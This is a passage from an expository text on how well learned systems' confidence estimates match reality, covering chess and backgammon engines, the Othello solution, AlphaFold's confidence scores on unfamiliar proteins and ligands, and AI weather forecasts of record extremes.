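Here $w$ stands for the network's weights, $Y_t$ for its estimate after $t$ moves and $\alpha$ for a small step size. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ shows how to change the weights to raise the estimate for position $k$, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. If the estimate drops from 60% to 50% after a bad dice roll, the rule lowers the 60% estimate a little, along with the estimates before it. At the end of the game the actual result replaces $Y_{t+1}$, so the network ultimately learns all its estimates from results.

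*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. The program then played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, without losing one. Leela Chess Zero uses the same method, training on games that volunteers' computers generate. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022) describes Leela's network as having two main outputs, a policy that suggests moves and a value for the position. A search follows the promising moves and averages the values of the positions it reaches.

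Training a network on game results produces probabilities, for the reason given earlier in explaining proper scores. Suppose the training games include 100 positions that the network can't tell apart, and the player to move wins 40, draws 35 and loses 25. The penalty is lowest when the network gives each position a 40% chance of a win, 35% of a draw and 25% of a loss.

These are frequencies in training games. In these games, unlike serious ones, Leela's training program deliberately plays some bad moves so that the network sees a variety of positions. If one of these blunders turns a draw into a loss, the result is misleading for every position before it. Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) describes a correction for such blunders as one of several changes that made Leela's estimated chances more realistic.

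### Why Leela reports draws separately

Until July 2019, Leela gave a single expected score, which counts a win as 1 and a draw as one half. Newer networks give separate chances of winning, drawing and losing. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* gives a sample output with a 39.5% chance of a win, 32.4% of a draw and 28.1% of a loss, for an expected score of 0.395 + 0.162 = 0.557. A position with an 11.4% chance of a win and an 88.6% chance of a draw has the same expected score but no chance of a loss, so a player who must avoid losing would much prefer it.

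The separate chances reveal disagreements between engines. In one drawn game of a computer championship final, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.00 from move 22 on. Leela gave both sides good winning chances until about move 50 and put the chance of a draw below 50%. The draw fits Stockfish's evaluation better, but a single game provides almost no evidence about calibration.

Leela's networks also give different estimates of the chance of a draw from the starting position. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) lists estimates from 43% to 65%. These can't all be right for the same set of games, but each could be roughly right for the games its network was trained on, since the playing strength and the share of random moves changed between training runs.

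### How Stockfish converts a score

Stockfish's search produces a score in internal units, which has no built-in meaning as a probability. Its developers recalibrate it by fitting a curve to the results of test games, much as Sagadinov and colleagues fitted a map to ipTM. For a score $x$ from White's side, the model is

$$P(\text{White wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(a-x)/b}},\qquad P(\text{Black wins})=\frac{1}{1+e^{(a+x)/b}},$$

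and the remaining probability goes to a draw. The parameter $a$ is the score at which White wins half the games, and $b$ controls how gradually the chance rises around that point. Stockfish displays a score equal to $a$ as +1.00. This is still called a pawn's advantage, although it no longer has a fixed connection with the value of a pawn.

The fit of 1 September 2026, which Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces, has $a$ at about 304 and $b$ at about 61. These values apply when the pieces left on the board add up to 58 points, counting a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9. (A full set is 78.) At $x=0$, each side wins with probability

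$$\frac{1}{1+e^{304/61}}\approx0.007,$$

which leaves about 98.7% for a draw. At $x=304$, the exponent in White's formula is 0, so White wins 50% of the time. Black's chance is about 1 in 20,000, so nearly all the other games are draws. An evaluation of +1.00 is therefore a long way from a coin toss between winning and losing.

The developers fitted the model to 109 million positions from about 2 million games between nearly equal versions of Stockfish. The games started from openings that favour one side, because top engines draw almost every game from a balanced start. Half of the positions came from drawn games, a share that would be much higher with ordinary openings. The main risk is that a user applies the curve to games unlike these. Overfitting is not a serious concern, because the model has only eight fitted numbers and the sample is so large.

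A change in the engine itself can be enough to cause trouble. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) gives the previous value of $a$, fitted in January, as 385. By the September fit, Stockfish won about 79% of its games from positions with an internal score of 385:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(304-385)/61}}\approx0.79.$$

Just before the update, Stockfish displayed +1.00 and a 50% chance of winning for positions that its latest versions won about four times in five. The correction changed only the displayed numbers. Stockfish chooses its moves by the internal score, so its play did not change.

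The winning chance that an evaluation implies also depends on the stage of the game. In a 2023 forum discussion, the chess grandmaster and engine developer Larry Kaufman noticed that an evaluation of +1.00 in the opening corresponded to a 58% chance of winning (Kaufman, in *Stockfish 16 evals*). Other participants explained that the developers had set +1.00 to mean a 50% chance at move 32. Kaufman thought that an evaluation should mean the same thing throughout the game, and worried that the discrepancy would lead to bad exchanges of pieces. The engine programmer Andreas Matthies replied that the score is only a tool for finding moves, and that it is not easy to train a network whose score keeps a constant meaning.

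Stockfish's current model uses the amount of material instead of the move number. By its formulas, an internal score of 304 gives a 57% chance of winning with all the pieces on the board but only about 35% when 17 points of material remain, such as a rook and four pawns against a rook and three pawns.

### The same evaluation in human games

The chess website Lichess also converts Stockfish's evaluations into chances, but with a curve fitted to games between its own users. *Exploring the python-chess module* gives the formula as

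$$\frac{100}{1+e^{-0.00368208\,c}},$$

where $c$ is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. Lichess labels the result "Win %", although it is an expected score that includes draws. According to *Comparing Different Ways to Calculate Accuracy*, the games were rapid ones between players rated about 2300 on the site.

That curve is too flat for grandmasters. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, a Lichess blog post, analysed about 4,500 recent games from tournaments with slow time limits, keeping those in which one player was rated above 2500 and the other was within 50 points. A curve of the same form fitted these games best with a constant of 0.007545, about twice Lichess's. The table compares the two human curves with Stockfish's September model.

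| Evaluation | Engine wins | Engine draws | Expected score, engines | Expected score, grandmasters | Expected score, Lichess players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| +0.50 | 8% | 92% | 54% | 59% | 55% |
| +1.00 | 50% | 50% | 75% | 68% | 59% |
| +1.50 | 92% | 8% | 96% | 76% | 63% |
| +2.00 | 99% | 1% | Almost 100% | 82% | 68% |

The engine and Lichess curves can both be well calibrated for their own players and still give wrong forecasts for the other group. A Lichess player who used the engine curve to predict their own results at +1.00 would expect 75 points from 100 such games but score about 59. Someone who used the Lichess curve to predict engine games would underestimate the score by the same amount.

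An advantage isn't always worth more to stronger players. At +0.50, grandmasters score better than engines, presumably because a strong engine defending a slightly worse position can almost always draw. Engines score far better at +1.50 because they rarely give up a winning position.

The columns are not on exactly the same scale, because the human curves use evaluations from earlier versions of Stockfish. The grandmaster curve also overestimates the score at +3.00 and above, where even very strong players sometimes fail to win from a winning position. The blogger found that an arctangent curve, which is more spread out, fit those results better. These problems are too small to explain why the Lichess curve is so much flatter than the engine curve.

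A single curve for humans would not work either, because the slope depends on the players' ratings, according to lecture notes from the University at Buffalo. According to Stockfish's documentation, a player can win from a negative evaluation against a weak opponent, and fast games produce fewer draws, so time limits also affect the curve.

Since 2023, Leela's users have instead been able to enter both players' Elo ratings, a standard measure of strength in which the difference between two ratings predicts the score of a match. Leela then adjusts its estimated chances for how accurately players at that level play and for any difference in their ratings. For one grandmaster game in *Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games*, entering a rating of 2800 lowered the estimated chance of a draw, because even the best humans make more mistakes than Leela.

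Leela's developers designed the first version of this adjustment for matches between top engines starting from nearly decisive openings, where rating differences don't mean the same thing as in ordinary chess. To simulate a 2700 player against a 2300 player, users had to enter ratings of 2750 and 2550. The developers corrected this in 2024 and describe the new chances as more realistic, but their two announcements include no comparison with the results of human games.

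### Evaluations and perfect play

Perfect play provides a standard that doesn't depend on the players. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw if both sides play perfectly. By this standard, the true chance of a win is always 0% or 100%. An engine's 70% could still be useful as a degree of belief, and it would be calibrated if 70% of the positions given that estimate were wins under perfect play.

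Self-play results only approximate the results of perfect play. As engines improve, an evaluation of 0.00 comes closer to a certain draw. If both sides played perfectly and the score separated won from drawn positions without error, $b$ would shrink to 0 and Stockfish's curve would become a step. Kaufman's rule of thumb is that, after a deep search at around move 32, +1.50 or more is probably a win with perfect play and +0.50 or less is probably a draw. The self-play model gives a 92% chance of a win at +1.50 and of a draw at +0.50. But when an engine plays itself, both sides have the same weaknesses, so if both miss a winning plan, the game ends in a draw and the position enters the data as drawish.

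An endgame tablebase lists the exact result of perfect play for every position with a given small set of pieces, and the moves that achieve it. The free ones cover up to seven pieces, including kings. Martin Müller's group at the University of Alberta has used them to test both engines.

Haque and colleagues studied nine types of endgame with three or four pieces, examining every position where the choice of move could change the result. They counted a mistake whenever Leela's move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table gives totals for the 20.6 million four-piece positions.

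| Version of Leela | Mistakes by the policy alone | Mistakes after a search of 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Early network (60 training updates) | 10% | 0.8% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

The strong network with search made 714 mistakes, or about one in 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces. It did worse where a result was rare. In endings with a queen against a rook, only 3.4% of the positions were draws, and the policy alone erred in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. It also made more mistakes at distances from mate that few positions share, which suggests it was trained on too few examples.

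Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, compared the two engines on 17 types of endgame, including samples of five-piece positions. Without search, Stockfish spoiled 1.47% of the wins and 1.67% of the draws, while Leela spoiled 1.32% and 1.07%. Searching 400 positions removed most of the mistakes in the four sets where they tried it. The error rates are higher than in the earlier study even for the same endgames. For example, Leela's policy spoiled 1.57% of the wins with a queen on each side, compared with 0.3% in the earlier study. The two studies used different versions of Leela, and Sadmine and colleagues set both engines to a rating of 2850, far below full strength, so their figures are better evidence of how the engines compare than of how well they can play.

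Both studies count wrong moves, so they measure how well the engines rank moves. A test of calibration would group positions by the engine's stated chance of winning and count how many in each group the tablebase lists as wins. Haque and colleagues leave the accuracy of Leela's value output to future work. Even a good result would apply only to simple endings, because openings and middlegames are unsolved, as Müller's group at the University of Alberta (2024) points out. Fluri and colleagues avoided the need for solved positions by checking whether Leela gives mirrored positions the same evaluation.

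### Drawn positions that look won

Fortresses are a well-known source of evaluation errors. A fortress is a position in which one side has a large material advantage but can't break through the other side's defence. In the simplest example, White has a bishop and a pawn on the edge of the board against a bare king. If the black king reaches the corner where the pawn would promote, and the bishop moves on squares of the opposite colour to that corner, White can never drive the king out, so the game is a draw even though White is four points ahead.

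Engines recognise this particular ending. With more pieces on the board, an engine may show an advantage of several pawns however long it searches, because extra material usually wins and every line it examines leaves the extra material in place. The stronger side can never make progress, but a search covers only a limited number of moves, and the game is drawn only after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If the evaluation stays high while the stronger side shuffles its pieces, the position may be a fortress.

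Haque and colleagues found a similar error in a position with few enough pieces to check. Two king moves won and a third only drew. Leela's value output, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.91 for the drawing move and 0.85 for the better-rated of the winning moves. Leela ranked the drawing move first until it had run about 12,000 simulations, thirty times the number in the main test. A value of 0.91 corresponds to an expected score of almost 96%, but the position after that move is a draw with perfect play.

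Engines can also overlook a win. *Chess AI* (2021) reports a composed puzzle in which the player to move can force checkmate. After examining 60 million positions, Leela gave its preferred move only a 5.9% chance of winning. It had devoted 7.4% of its search to the check that begins the solution. Composers design such puzzles to be hard to solve, so this example doesn't show how often engines miss a win in ordinary games.

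Stockfish's win model gives a rough upper limit on how common fortresses are in its test games. Games that reach a fortress end in draws, and the fit includes them. Since the model gives an evaluation of +2.00 a 99% chance of winning, fortresses can account for no more than about 1% of positions with that evaluation, if the fitted curve is accurate there. But this average is of little use to a player whose favourite opening often leads to blocked positions, where fortresses are much more common.

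Even a correct verdict of "draw" doesn't predict the result between human players. In a forum post, Uri Blass (2026, in *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames*) complains that Stockfish gives 0.00 to many drawn positions that offer very different practical chances. Against an opponent who might make a mistake, he would rather know which of these positions is hardest to defend.

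### The solution of Othello

Othello allows a comparison with perfect play from a much earlier stage of the game. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports a proof that the game is a draw. The proof depended on engine estimates to keep the work manageable.

In Othello, Black and White fill a board of 64 squares, and the player with more discs at the end wins. Takizawa listed all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, leaving out mirror images and positions with no legal move. An engine called Edax evaluated each one for ten seconds, or longer if it looked close to a draw. An algorithm then used these estimates to choose 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove that the starting position is a draw. The proof doesn't need every position because, if Black has one move that secures at least a draw, Black's other moves can't lower the result.

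Takizawa then checked the predictions by exhaustive search, solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares and examining about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in all. All 2,587 predictions were correct.

The algorithm selected the 2,587 positions because they made a short proof, and many of them share later positions, so this result doesn't set a limit on Edax's error rate across all three million. With a random sample of the same size, the same result would put the error rate below about 0.12% with 95% confidence. Takizawa also searched only far enough to establish who would win or whether the game would be drawn, so the result doesn't show how accurate Edax's predicted margins were. Edax gave no probabilities to check for calibration.

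Later in the game, the estimates were less reliable. At 36 empty squares, exact results sometimes contradicted them, and the program had to select further positions to solve. Some positions that seemed clearly decided also took surprisingly long to solve. Takizawa suspects that Edax's evaluation before any search has large systematic errors in positions that rarely occur in real games. A proof has to cover many such positions because it must include replies to bad moves as well as good ones. He concludes that even a very lopsided estimate cannot replace a proof.

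### Strong moves from inaccurate estimates

TD-Gammon shows that an engine can choose moves well even when its estimates are inaccurate. Because of the dice, a backgammon position has a true value between a win and a loss even with perfect play. Players call this value the equity and measure it in points. A normal win is worth 1 point, a double win (a gammon) 2 and a rare triple win 3, and losses are negative.

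Tesauro reports that TD-Gammon's equity estimates were commonly wrong by a tenth of a point or more. Master-level play often requires choosing between moves that differ by much less, yet TD-Gammon consistently chose well. The positions it compared were nearly identical because each was one move away from the same position, so the network's errors on them were nearly the same and cancelled in the comparison.

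If the errors on two positions have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$, the error in the difference between their estimates has standard deviation

$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.1 points, errors follow a bell curve, and one move is truly better than another by 0.03. If the errors are unrelated, the estimated difference between the moves has a typical error of 0.14, and the network picks the better move about 58% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.98, each estimate is just as inaccurate, but the typical error in the difference falls to 0.02 and the network picks the better move about 93% of the time.

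TD-Gammon's results against people support this account. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point. TD-Gammon also changed how experts play three opening rolls. For decades they had moved a checker to a square where the opponent could hit it, hoping to build a strong position. TD-Gammon rated a quieter move higher. A few top players used that move successfully in tournaments, and it soon became the standard choice.

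Much of the other evidence for TD-Gammon's judgment came from rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end thousands of times with different dice and averages the results. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025) describes rollouts as using a fixed policy for both sides, so they estimate the equity between two copies of that player, not the equity under perfect play. When TD-Gammon rolls out its own preferred moves, it could repeat its own misjudgment. Tesauro acknowledges this worry in principle but reports that experts had found rollouts trustworthy for choosing moves, even with programs of intermediate strength. Tournament success is better evidence because the opponents were not copies of TD-Gammon.

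Tesauro also warned that self-play can fail more badly in games without dice, because a program may explore only a narrow part of the game and learn values that hold only against itself. Go programs have since failed in unfamiliar positions. AlphaGo lost its fourth game against Lee Sedol this way, although it had learned from human games as well as self-play, and KataGo later lost to opponents trained to beat it.

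The accuracy of an individual estimate matters again when a player offers to double the stakes. The opponent can give up and lose 1 point, or play on for 2. If the opponent's chance of winning is $p$, playing on is worth $2(2p-1)$ points, ignoring gammons and further doubles, so it is the better choice when $p$ is above 25%. An equity error of a tenth of a point shifts $p$ by five percentage points, so a program could estimate 22% when the true chance is 27% and resign a game it should have continued. The decision depends on the estimate for a single position, so there is no similar error in another position's estimate to cancel this one. Robertie found minor errors in TD-Gammon's doubling, and Tesauro reports that rollouts by intermediate programs were less reliable for doubling decisions than for choosing moves.

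## Confidence on cases unlike the training data

Takizawa suspected that Edax's evaluations are least accurate in positions that rarely occur in real games. Any system that learns from examples carries a similar risk, because its accuracy often falls under distribution shift, when people use it on cases that differ from those it learned from. Users can cope if its confidence falls too.

Suppose a system is right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If it states 90% confidence for the familiar cases and 60% for the unfamiliar ones, it is calibrated on both, and users know which predictions to check. They get no such warning if it states 90% throughout. An ordinary test may miss the problem too, because with 19 familiar cases for every unfamiliar one, the overall success rate is 88.5%, very close to the stated 90%. It is also possible that accuracy doesn't fall at all on unfamiliar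 cases.

To test whether a system's confidence estimates hold up on unfamiliar cases, researchers have to measure how unfamiliar each case is. Release date is a weak measure, because a protein structure published last month can be almost identical to one from ten years ago. Similarity to the closest training case is a better measure, but it depends on which features the researcher compares.

### New protein folds

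Jumper and colleagues report that AlphaFold remains accurate on proteins whose overall shape, or fold, was absent from the training data. On the 3,144 recent protein chains without a close relative in the training set, the median backbone error was 1.46 Å over the best-fitting 95% of residues. In a run made after the CASP14 contest, AlphaFold also correctly arranged the domains of a 2,180-residue contest protein that had no relative of known structure.

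Even when a protein's shape is unlike any in the training data, AlphaFold can also use the sequences of related proteins. About 98% of the residue pairs that change together over evolution are close in space, according to Lee and Porter (2026) in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*. The aligned sequences can therefore reveal which residues touch even if no laboratory has solved a similar structure. AlphaFold 2 does worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack this information, as Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*.

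These results measure accuracy. The calibration fits for pLDDT combined data from familiar and unfamiliar chains, so they don't show whether the score was equally well calibrated on new folds.

### Proteins that switch folds

Some proteins have two correct structures. RfaH, which helps bacteria control gene activity, has a section that forms a bundle of helices until the protein binds a particular stretch of DNA and the enzyme that reads it. That section then refolds into a sheet. Lee and Porter estimate that such fold switchers make up perhaps 4 to 5% of proteins.

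Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, tested several AlphaFold methods on 92 proteins that switch between two folds. Both structures of each protein were probably in AlphaFold 2's training data. A method succeeded on a protein if it produced both shapes of the switching region at least once. AlphaFold 2 with standard settings succeeded on 11 proteins and AlphaFold 3 on 7. The best method, AF-cluster, which splits the aligned sequences into small groups and makes a separate prediction from each, succeeded on 18. Together, the methods succeeded on 32 proteins after more than 280,000 predictions.

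On these proteins, the confidence score pLDDT did not help to pick out the correct structures, and it tended to be higher for wrong ones. About 30% of all AF-cluster predictions matched neither known shape, compared with nearly 70% of its highest-ranked predictions. AF-cluster found the less commonly predicted shape for 18 proteins, but a filter for high confidence kept only 7 of them.

Two details make this less damning. AF-cluster's groups often contain ten sequences or fewer, while AlphaFold 2 needs about 32 for reliable predictions, so poor input may explain some of the low scores. For PimA, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, low confidence did mark doubtful predictions. About 53% of the roughly 1,400 predictions matched none of its four known states, and nearly all of those predictions had an average confidence (pLDDT) below 70.

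Chakravarty and colleagues then tried seven proteins with a structure that AlphaFold had not seen in training. About 280,000 more predictions produced one success. Five of the seven were distant relatives of RfaH. AF-cluster generated helices for four of these, but with an average pLDDT of 50 or less, and it generated similar low-confidence helices for two relatives that appear not to switch. The low scores correctly indicated that the helices might be wrong, but they didn't distinguish real helices from false ones.

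Another of the seven, BCCIPα, shares 80% of its sequence with BCCIPβ but has a completely different experimental structure. AF-cluster gave it BCCIPβ's structure in 54% of predictions and never predicted the experimental one. This case is not quite settled, because BCCIPα was bound to a partner in the experiment, and nobody has determined its structure when unbound.

#### Evidence of memorised shapes

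To test whether AlphaFold 2 was relying on memorized structures, Chakravarty and colleagues gave it only the sequence of RfaH's switching section, without related sequences, and ran it for a single pass. All 25 predictions were helical bundles. In experiments, the isolated section folds into a sheet. It forms the bundle only when attached to the rest of the protein, as in the structure that was probably in AlphaFold's training data. The network seems to have associated the sequence with that structure without learning what holds the bundle together.

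Wayment-Steele and colleagues, who developed AF-cluster, dispute this account. They argue that AlphaFold 2 predicts the second shape from residues that change together within each group of sequences. When they shuffled the columns of the alignments to destroy that pattern, AlphaFold 2 predicted the right shapes less often.

Lee and Porter reply with results from CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that Bryant and Noé retrained after removing alternative structures from the training data. In their own test, CFold correctly predicted 57% of the alternative structures, mostly those involving small or moderate changes. But none of its 1,200 predictions for RfaH and another fold switcher, Mad2, agreed with experiment when it used the AF-cluster groups at the centre of the dispute. With the full alignment, it predicted one shape of each protein correctly.

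This is good evidence that AlphaFold 2 needed the second shape in its training data. The shuffling result is consistent with this, since a network may need a recognisable pattern in the sequences to reproduce a structure it was trained on. Porter is an author of both the original criticism and the reply, so a test by a group outside the dispute would be useful.

The most common predicted shape is usually the one best represented in the training data, according to Lee and Porter. Confidence scores therefore tend to be higher for a familiar shape than for a correct alternative. But familiarity doesn't explain every high score. For a paired form of the immune protein XCL1, AlphaFold 3 predicted a structure that was more than 16 Å from the observed one and that no experiment has found. The ordered parts of that prediction still had an average pLDDT above 70.

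CF-random, a later method designed to use the structures AlphaFold memorized in training, finds more second shapes of proteins than earlier methods did. Lee and Porter report that some correct second shapes still get low confidence, and that no AlphaFold method they tried could predict the structure of pro-interleukin-18. AlphaFold instead predicts the structure of interleukin-18, a related protein in its training data.

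### Repeated random sequences

Sarti and Cazals found many suspicious coils called beta solenoids in the AlphaFold Database. Pratt, Elliott and colleagues (2025) produced the error on purpose in *AlphaFold 2, but not AlphaFold 3, predicts confident but unrealistic β-solenoid structures*. They had noticed a very confident prediction for a meaningless sequence made by shuffling a repeat from a protein. They then generated random sequences of various lengths, repeated each one exactly, and ran AlphaFold 2 on the results.

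AlphaFold 2 often folded repeating sequences into beta solenoids and gave these structures high confidence, but many were physically implausible. Because the sequence repeats, the same amino acid can sit directly above its own copy on every turn of the coil. If that amino acid is charged, the predicted structure has a column of like charges in its interior that repel each other, with nothing to balance them.

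No laboratory has solved structures for these artificial sequences, so the evidence that the predictions are wrong comes from chemistry rather than a measured lDDT. That evidence is still strong, because evolution has not selected random sequences to fold. Lee and Porter suggest that AlphaFold 2 may have learned a false association between repetition and solenoids. Pratt and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3 doesn't make these confident errors, but the AlphaFold 2 predictions in the public database still contain errors of this kind.

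### Small molecules in familiar proteins

AlphaFold 3 and similar programs also predict how a ligand (a small molecule, such as a drug) sits in a protein. The ligand's position and shape there are called its pose. Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether accuracy depends on having similar poses in the training data. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 high-quality structures released after 30 September 2021, the training cut-off of the four programs they compared: AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1.

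Each structure was compared with the most similar case in the training data. The similarity score is the share of the binding pocket that the two proteins have in common, multiplied by the overlap between their ligands' shapes and chemical features. If 80% of the pocket matches and the ligands overlap by 50%, the similarity is 40 out of 100. A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was within 2 Å of its true position and its distances to the surrounding protein scored above 0.8 on a version of lDDT.

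All four programs succeeded less often as similarity to the training data fell. Between 90 and 92% of predictions had an accurate pocket by the lDDT measure, so the proteins themselves were not the main problem. Even at a similarity of 30 to 40, the training data contained the protein, or one much like it, but not a ligand in that pose. The closest training case shared on average more than 60% of its sequence and 80% of its pocket with the test case.

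The unfamiliar cases are not unusually hard in physical terms, as Škrinjar and colleagues showed with physics-based docking, which tries the ligand in many positions and scores the forces. Given the true shape of the protein, docking worked about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data. A user wouldn't have the true shape, so it would be unfair to compare docking's accuracy with AlphaFold 3's. Copying the ligand's position from the closest training structure came close to AlphaFold 3's results on the familiar cases, at least when the researchers ignored the finer contacts with the protein.

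More data has not fixed this so far. Boltz-2 was trained on almost two more years of structures, over 25,000 entries, and did no better than Boltz-1 on unfamiliar cases. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking*, which presents a separate benchmark, PoseBench, also found that these programs do poorly on new poses, although they generally outperform older docking methods. Of the four development teams, only Protenix's had listed memorisation as an expected limitation. Other developers, including those of OpenFold3 and Pearl, have since used Runs N' Poses to examine their own models.

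#### Does ipTM fall with accuracy?

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether ipTM between ligand and protein separates successful predictions from failures. For each program they chose the cut-off that worked best over all predictions. It was 0.75 for Chai-1, 0.92 for AlphaFold 3, 0.95 for Boltz-1 and 0.99 for Protenix, so a score of 0.9 indicates success for Chai-1 but failure for Protenix. They then drew 250 successes and 250 failures at each level of similarity to the training data and counted how many the cut-off classified correctly. It classified 70 to 90% correctly for Boltz-1 and less than 75% for the other programs, compared with 50% for guessing. These percentages showed no clear trend with similarity.

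Discrimination therefore held up on unfamiliar cases, at a modest level. But the equal numbers of successes and failures hide the fall in accuracy that a user would face. Suppose the cut-off passes 75% of successes and 25% of failures everywhere, and the success rate falls from 80% on familiar cases to 20% on unfamiliar ones (invented figures):

| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|
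| Predictions that are right | 80% | 20% |
| Predictions that pass the cut-off | 65% | 35% |
| Right among those that pass | 92% | 43% |

In this example, confidence falls much less than accuracy does, and predictions with a score that was reliable on familiar cases are wrong more often than right on unfamiliar ones. A recalibration map fitted mostly to familiar complexes would have the same fault, much like the ipTM map that failed to transfer to other protein pairs. Most available data resemble the training data. About 75% of the ligands in Runs N' Poses have a similarity above 50, as do 87% of the complexes in PoseBusters, an older benchmark.

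A user could compute how similar a case is to the training data and trust the prediction less when similarity is low, but even high similarity doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. Škrinjar and colleagues warn that a small chemical change can alter a ligand's pose while the programs still predict the old one with high confidence. Other researchers changed the amino acids in a binding pocket so that the ligand should no longer bind, and the programs still placed it there.

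### Record heat, cold and wind

Novelty is simple to measure in weather, because a record is more extreme than any earlier measurement at that place. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for its grid point and calendar month in the reanalysis. They found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records for 2020. Neighbouring points often break a record in the same heatwave, so the number of separate events is far smaller.

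Zhang and colleagues compared three machine-learning models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with the European Centre's high-resolution physics model, HRES. The learned models were mostly more accurate across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking weather at nearly every lead time. The learned models forecast too few records and underestimated their severity, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a soft cap on the models' predictions.

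Each of these models gives a single forecast, so the study tests accuracy but not confidence. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also argues that the comparison is unfair, because the learned models predict the average of the possible outcomes while HRES produces one of them.

Their objection explains the missing records better than it explains the larger errors. Suppose the temperature is equally likely to reach 34 or 38 °C and the record is 37. A forecast of the average, 36, never predicts a record, while a single realistic run predicts a record half the time, which is correct. But on the days that reach 38, the average is always 2 degrees too low, while the single run is right half the time and 4 degrees too low otherwise. Both are 2 degrees too low on average, and the single run has the larger root-mean-square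 error. So HRES must also have had better information about the record days, or a tendency to run warmer. Wessel and colleagues' own data are compatible with either explanation, since HRES was above the average of the European Centre's ensemble on more than 80% of heat records.

#### Ensembles on record heat

Their stronger reply is a test of ensembles. Wessel and colleagues compared ENS over land in 2022 with the versions of GenCast and FGN that run on operational weather data. They also included a recalibrated ENS, which fits a bell curve for each place using forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The Brier and frequency figures below are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column covers lead times from half a day to five days.

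| Ensemble | Brier score for heat records, improvement on ENS | Records observed for each one forecast | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | – | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| ENS, recalibrated | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

Heat records happened 48% more often than ENS's probabilities implied. The learned ensembles were close to calibrated and slightly overstated the risk. After recalibration, ENS overstated the risk too, probably because the recalibration used a bell curve, which gives too much probability to extreme heat. In the July 2022 heatwave, London was hotter than every ENS member predicted, even 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, especially GenCast, still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the observed value.

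By these figures, GenCast and FGN stayed well calibrated on record heat, but the result depends heavily on the reference data used to score them. The table uses the European Centre's operational analysis, the same kind of data used to tune these versions of the models. Against the reanalysis, the two models' advantage over ENS largely disappeared, and ENS had the better Brier score for records at some lead times. Only 317,268 record cases for 2022 appear in both datasets, out of 795,818 in the analysis and 622,799 in the reanalysis.

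Wessel and colleagues therefore also used readings from 5,778 weather stations. FGN's Brier score for records was 10% better than that of ENS at three days and 19% better at three and a half, and GenCast's was 7% and 16% better, which supports the ranking. The calibration results are less reassuring, because 50 to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63% for ENS. Some of these misses come from comparing a single thermometer with the average over a grid square, but someone who needs a forecast for one town has the same problem.

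Not every record in this test is new to the models. FGN was tested on 2022, and its training data included years after 2017, some of which may have broken the same records. A record temperature in London may also be ordinary for a summer day in Madrid, and the same network forecasts both. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast accurately predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

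Researchers have more control over what a model has seen when they remove extreme events from the training data and retrain it. Wessel and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues' 2025 experiment, which withheld strong cyclones, as a way to learn how much forecasts of extremes depend on similar past events. To test confidence, researchers would need to retrain an ensemble this way and check whether its spread widened enough to include the stronger storms. Wessel and colleagues accept that their own results, from one year and one variable, don't rule out limits on extrapolation.

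Zhang and his colleague Sebastian Engelke are now also testing ensembles, which they suspect have similar limits, according to *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026). Their team's proposed remedies include adding simulated extremes to the training data and combining learned models with physics (Karlsruhe Institute of Technology [KIT], 2026).

### GenCast over a whole winter

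In *Seasonal forecasting using the GenCast probabilistic machine learning model*, Antonio, Strommen and Christensen (2026) tested GenCast on four-month forecasts instead of fifteen-day ones, which is a different task. They started a coarser version of the model on 1 November of each year from 1994 and ran it to the end of February, about 240 steps instead of 30. Over a season, the slowly changing ocean strongly influences the weather, but GenCast can't predict the ocean that far ahead, so the researchers supplied the sea temperatures in two ways. In one set of runs, they held the sea temperature's difference from normal at its 1 November value. In the other, they used the temperatures that actually occurred.

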